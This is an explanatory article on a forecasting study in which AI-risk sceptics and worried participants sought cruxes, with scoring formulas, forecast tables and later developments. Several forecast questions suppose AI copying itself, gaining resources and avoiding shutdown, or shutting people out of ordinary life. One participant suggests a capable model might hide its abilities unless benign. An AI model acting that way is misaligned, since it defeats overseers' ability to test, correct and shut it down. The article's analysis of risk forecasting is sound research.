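Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of them cited governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out that spring. One sceptic, who had started far below 0.1%, raised their forecast tenfold without prompting from the other side. This person saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and someone who expects to raise a forecast should already have raised it.

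Each group could list the other's best arguments in terms close to the other's own, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, which makes stubbornness more likely. Small shifts are also common in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

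### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for quick ten-minute forecasts and four that deserved about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it did. Their estimate if it didn't happen follows from the other numbers:

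risk now = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't

This equation limits the chance a sceptic can give to a large rise in their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much closer its answer was expected to bring a sceptic and a worried participant. The highest-scoring question that closes by 2030 asked whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows the forecasts of two participants under the study's aliases, Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (worried).

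| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The scorers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds to get a single probability for the event, about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point smaller than it is now.

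The official score uses logarithms, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a move from 15% to 18%. If the two forecasts are p and q, the disagreement is:

(p − q) × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))]

Blake and Yael's disagreement measures 1.13 now. It would rise to 1.60 if METR finds the abilities and fall to 0.92 if it doesn't. The expected value is 1.07, so answering the question would reduce their disagreement by an expected 5.35%.

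The gap shrinks only if METR finds nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried. It shrinks on average only because the two disagree about how likely METR is to find something. By Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 percentage points. A good crux is therefore an event that one side thinks is much more likely than the other does.

People who interpret evidence in the same way would also move further apart after bad news. Suppose a discovery is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. It would multiply everyone's odds of catastrophe by ten, taking a sceptic from 0.12% to 1.2% and a worried person from 20% to 71%. The sceptic would need three independent discoveries of this strength to get above 50%. One equally strong piece of good news would instead take the worried person from 20% to 2.4%, nearly closing the gap.

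### What would change each side's mind

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The table shows the median forecasts for that question and five others. Before any of these events, the median risk was 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: worried |
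| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
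| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in theory | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 | 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% |

The worried group's median for the METR question stays the same because its members disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, while others thought it would show that the tests worked. One member would have lowered their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a model powerful enough to pass would probably reveal its abilities only if it were on our side.

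Each group would learn most from seeing people it already trusted change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median estimate among worried participants would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all. On average, learning whether the researchers had halved their estimates would widen the disagreement by about 10%.

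Fast economic growth over the next few years would give neither group much evidence. Growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would matter more to the worried group, who gave it a median chance of 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a sign that people could control it. A boom would therefore settle the argument about growth but not the one about risk.

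These conditional forecasts are also unstable. One question described an AI disaster followed within three years by a larger one. The worried group's median risk if this happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, which was below where they had started.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Extinction counted, and so did AI cutting the world's population by half or making life so bad that the median country's average life satisfaction fell below 4 out of 10. (It was about 5.7 at the time.)

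| Period | Sceptics | Worried participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is therefore about when severe harm would happen. The worried group's figures imply a risk of about 0.56% a year until 2100, and the sceptics' about 0.10%. In the 22nd century the sceptics' rate is higher, at about 0.14% a year compared with 0.05%. If the rates before 2100 were constant, the chance of severe harm within fifty years would be about 24% for the worried group and 5% for the sceptics.

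The two groups were even further apart on when AI would become the main force deciding the future, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking. The sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI gaining such power, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind, and society might choose not to use the technology widely.

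The agreement is weaker than it looks because the question changed to cover both more kinds of harm and a longer period. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the broader list of harms, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over a thousand years. Most of the convergence in relative terms therefore came from counting more kinds of harm, but in percentage points the broader list widened the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrowed it to 10.

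*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The finding holds only if "catastrophe" includes a miserable world that people survive. Nobody has a record of accuracy over a thousand years, and people with no clear view may choose moderate numbers, which would make the groups look more alike.

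### Conditional trees

The institute also tried building conditional trees by asking specialists one at a time. A tree starts from an outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and adds earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Each event has a factor by which it would multiply the risk. If a specialist puts the risk at 10% and an event would double it, the risk becomes 20% on the branch where the event happens.

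For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change the interviewee's estimate, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. They turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight highly skilled forecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts.

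The answer to a question scoring 100% would settle whether AI causes extinction. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question for 2050 about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively. The highest-scoring question for 2030, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems somewhere would shut people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year or stopping 5% of its voters from taking part in a national election.

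For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. None scored above 0.28%. Among questions that close by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, but even the best would leave nearly all of the uncertainty in place.

The scores come from a few sceptical forecasters who spent no more than a minute on each question, so the scores mainly show what would persuade sceptics. These forecasters found questions about actual harm the most informative. The experts, whose average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, also valued questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. The forecasting sites had relatively few questions on either subject and many on how fast AI would improve.

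### What has happened since 2023

Nearly all the cruxes from 2023 are questions about whether something will happen by 2030, so any answer that comes early has to be yes. The METR question can't be answered no until the end of 2030, and no is the answer most likely to bring the two groups closer to agreement.

One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of numbers, or one of the open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The answer is almost certainly yes already, because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 should qualify. A panel has only to agree that the key ideas came from AI, and there is no waiting period, unlike for the forecasts that depend on the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules. The median sceptic had put the chance of a yes at 20% and the median worried participant at 10%, so the sceptics were closer.

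The result surprised both groups but should hardly affect their disagreement. In 2023 the sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's median was 20% if AI solved one and about 24% if it didn't, so a solution would have slightly reassured them.

We may soon know whether AI can forecast better than a team of superforecasters. Sceptics put the chance that an AI system would beat the median of a team of ten by 2030 at 19%, and worried participants put it at 33%. Several models had roughly matched superforecasters by July 2026, but the question requires AI to beat a team. If AI does, the forecasts of risk would change only a little. The US government could also still require safety tests before companies release AI systems. The worried group thought this 80% likely by 2030, and the sceptics 10%. Amodei was still calling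 for mandatory outside testing in November 2026.

It is harder to tell whether the two sides have moved closer on catastrophe, because later surveys had different respondents and questions. LEAP's superforecasters and experts now nearly agree on how large AI's impact will be by 2040, after both raised their ratings, but that scale doesn't measure danger. The AI safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, about what the worried group gave for a narrower outcome in 2023. This gives no sign that the most worried specialists have become less worried, but it doesn't show whether the sceptics' views have changed.

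### Different standards of evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the sceptics and the worried group disagreed partly about what counts as good evidence on any subject. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to predict the end of a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group thought it extraordinary to expect people to live safely alongside something more intelligent, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

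The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The worried group replied that past frequencies are a poor guide to something that has never happened. Waiting for a demonstration may mean getting it too late, but trusting theory can make people sure of a disaster that never comes, as with many past predictions about technology.

A probability may also be a poor way to express ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is 1 in 6 if you count only the known star, and 4 in 6 if you count all the possible ones. Two people with the same information could therefore report 17% and 67%. A similar difference may separate the sceptics, who mostly count what someone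 has demonstrated, from the worried group, who count what nobody has ruled out. It can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also expected different things to happen by 2030.

### Different views of how institutions respond

The other explanation is that the two groups disagreed about how people would react to danger. Many sceptics expected society to notice harmful AI and restrain it, as it has restrained other dangerous technologies. Worried participants expected competition to push companies and governments into taking risks, even if they knew the risks were unwise.

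Some evidence from the study supports this explanation. Several worried participants were swayed more by the changes in public attitudes in the spring of 2023 than by any argument, including one who went from 60% to 30%. But when the organisers asked the group to imagine the US adopting several specific AI policies, most expected their forecasts to change only slightly. People may be poor judges of what will persuade them, which would make all the crux scores less reliable.

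The sceptics thought mandatory testing by 2030 unlikely, so their confidence can't have depended much on early regulation. They seem to have expected a strong response only after AI had done visible harm. Two disasters in a row, the second larger than the first, would therefore have been one of their clearest warning signs. Their median estimate of the risk would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3%, because a second disaster would mean that people had failed to react to the first. The top-scoring question from the conditional trees also combines mass deaths with a failed response.

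Evidence of this kind may not arrive by 2030. The median worried participant gave the two disasters a 5% chance of happening by then, and the median sceptic gave them 0.25%. If only one happens, the sceptics would expect governments and companies to prevent a larger one, while the worried group would expect competition to continue much as before.
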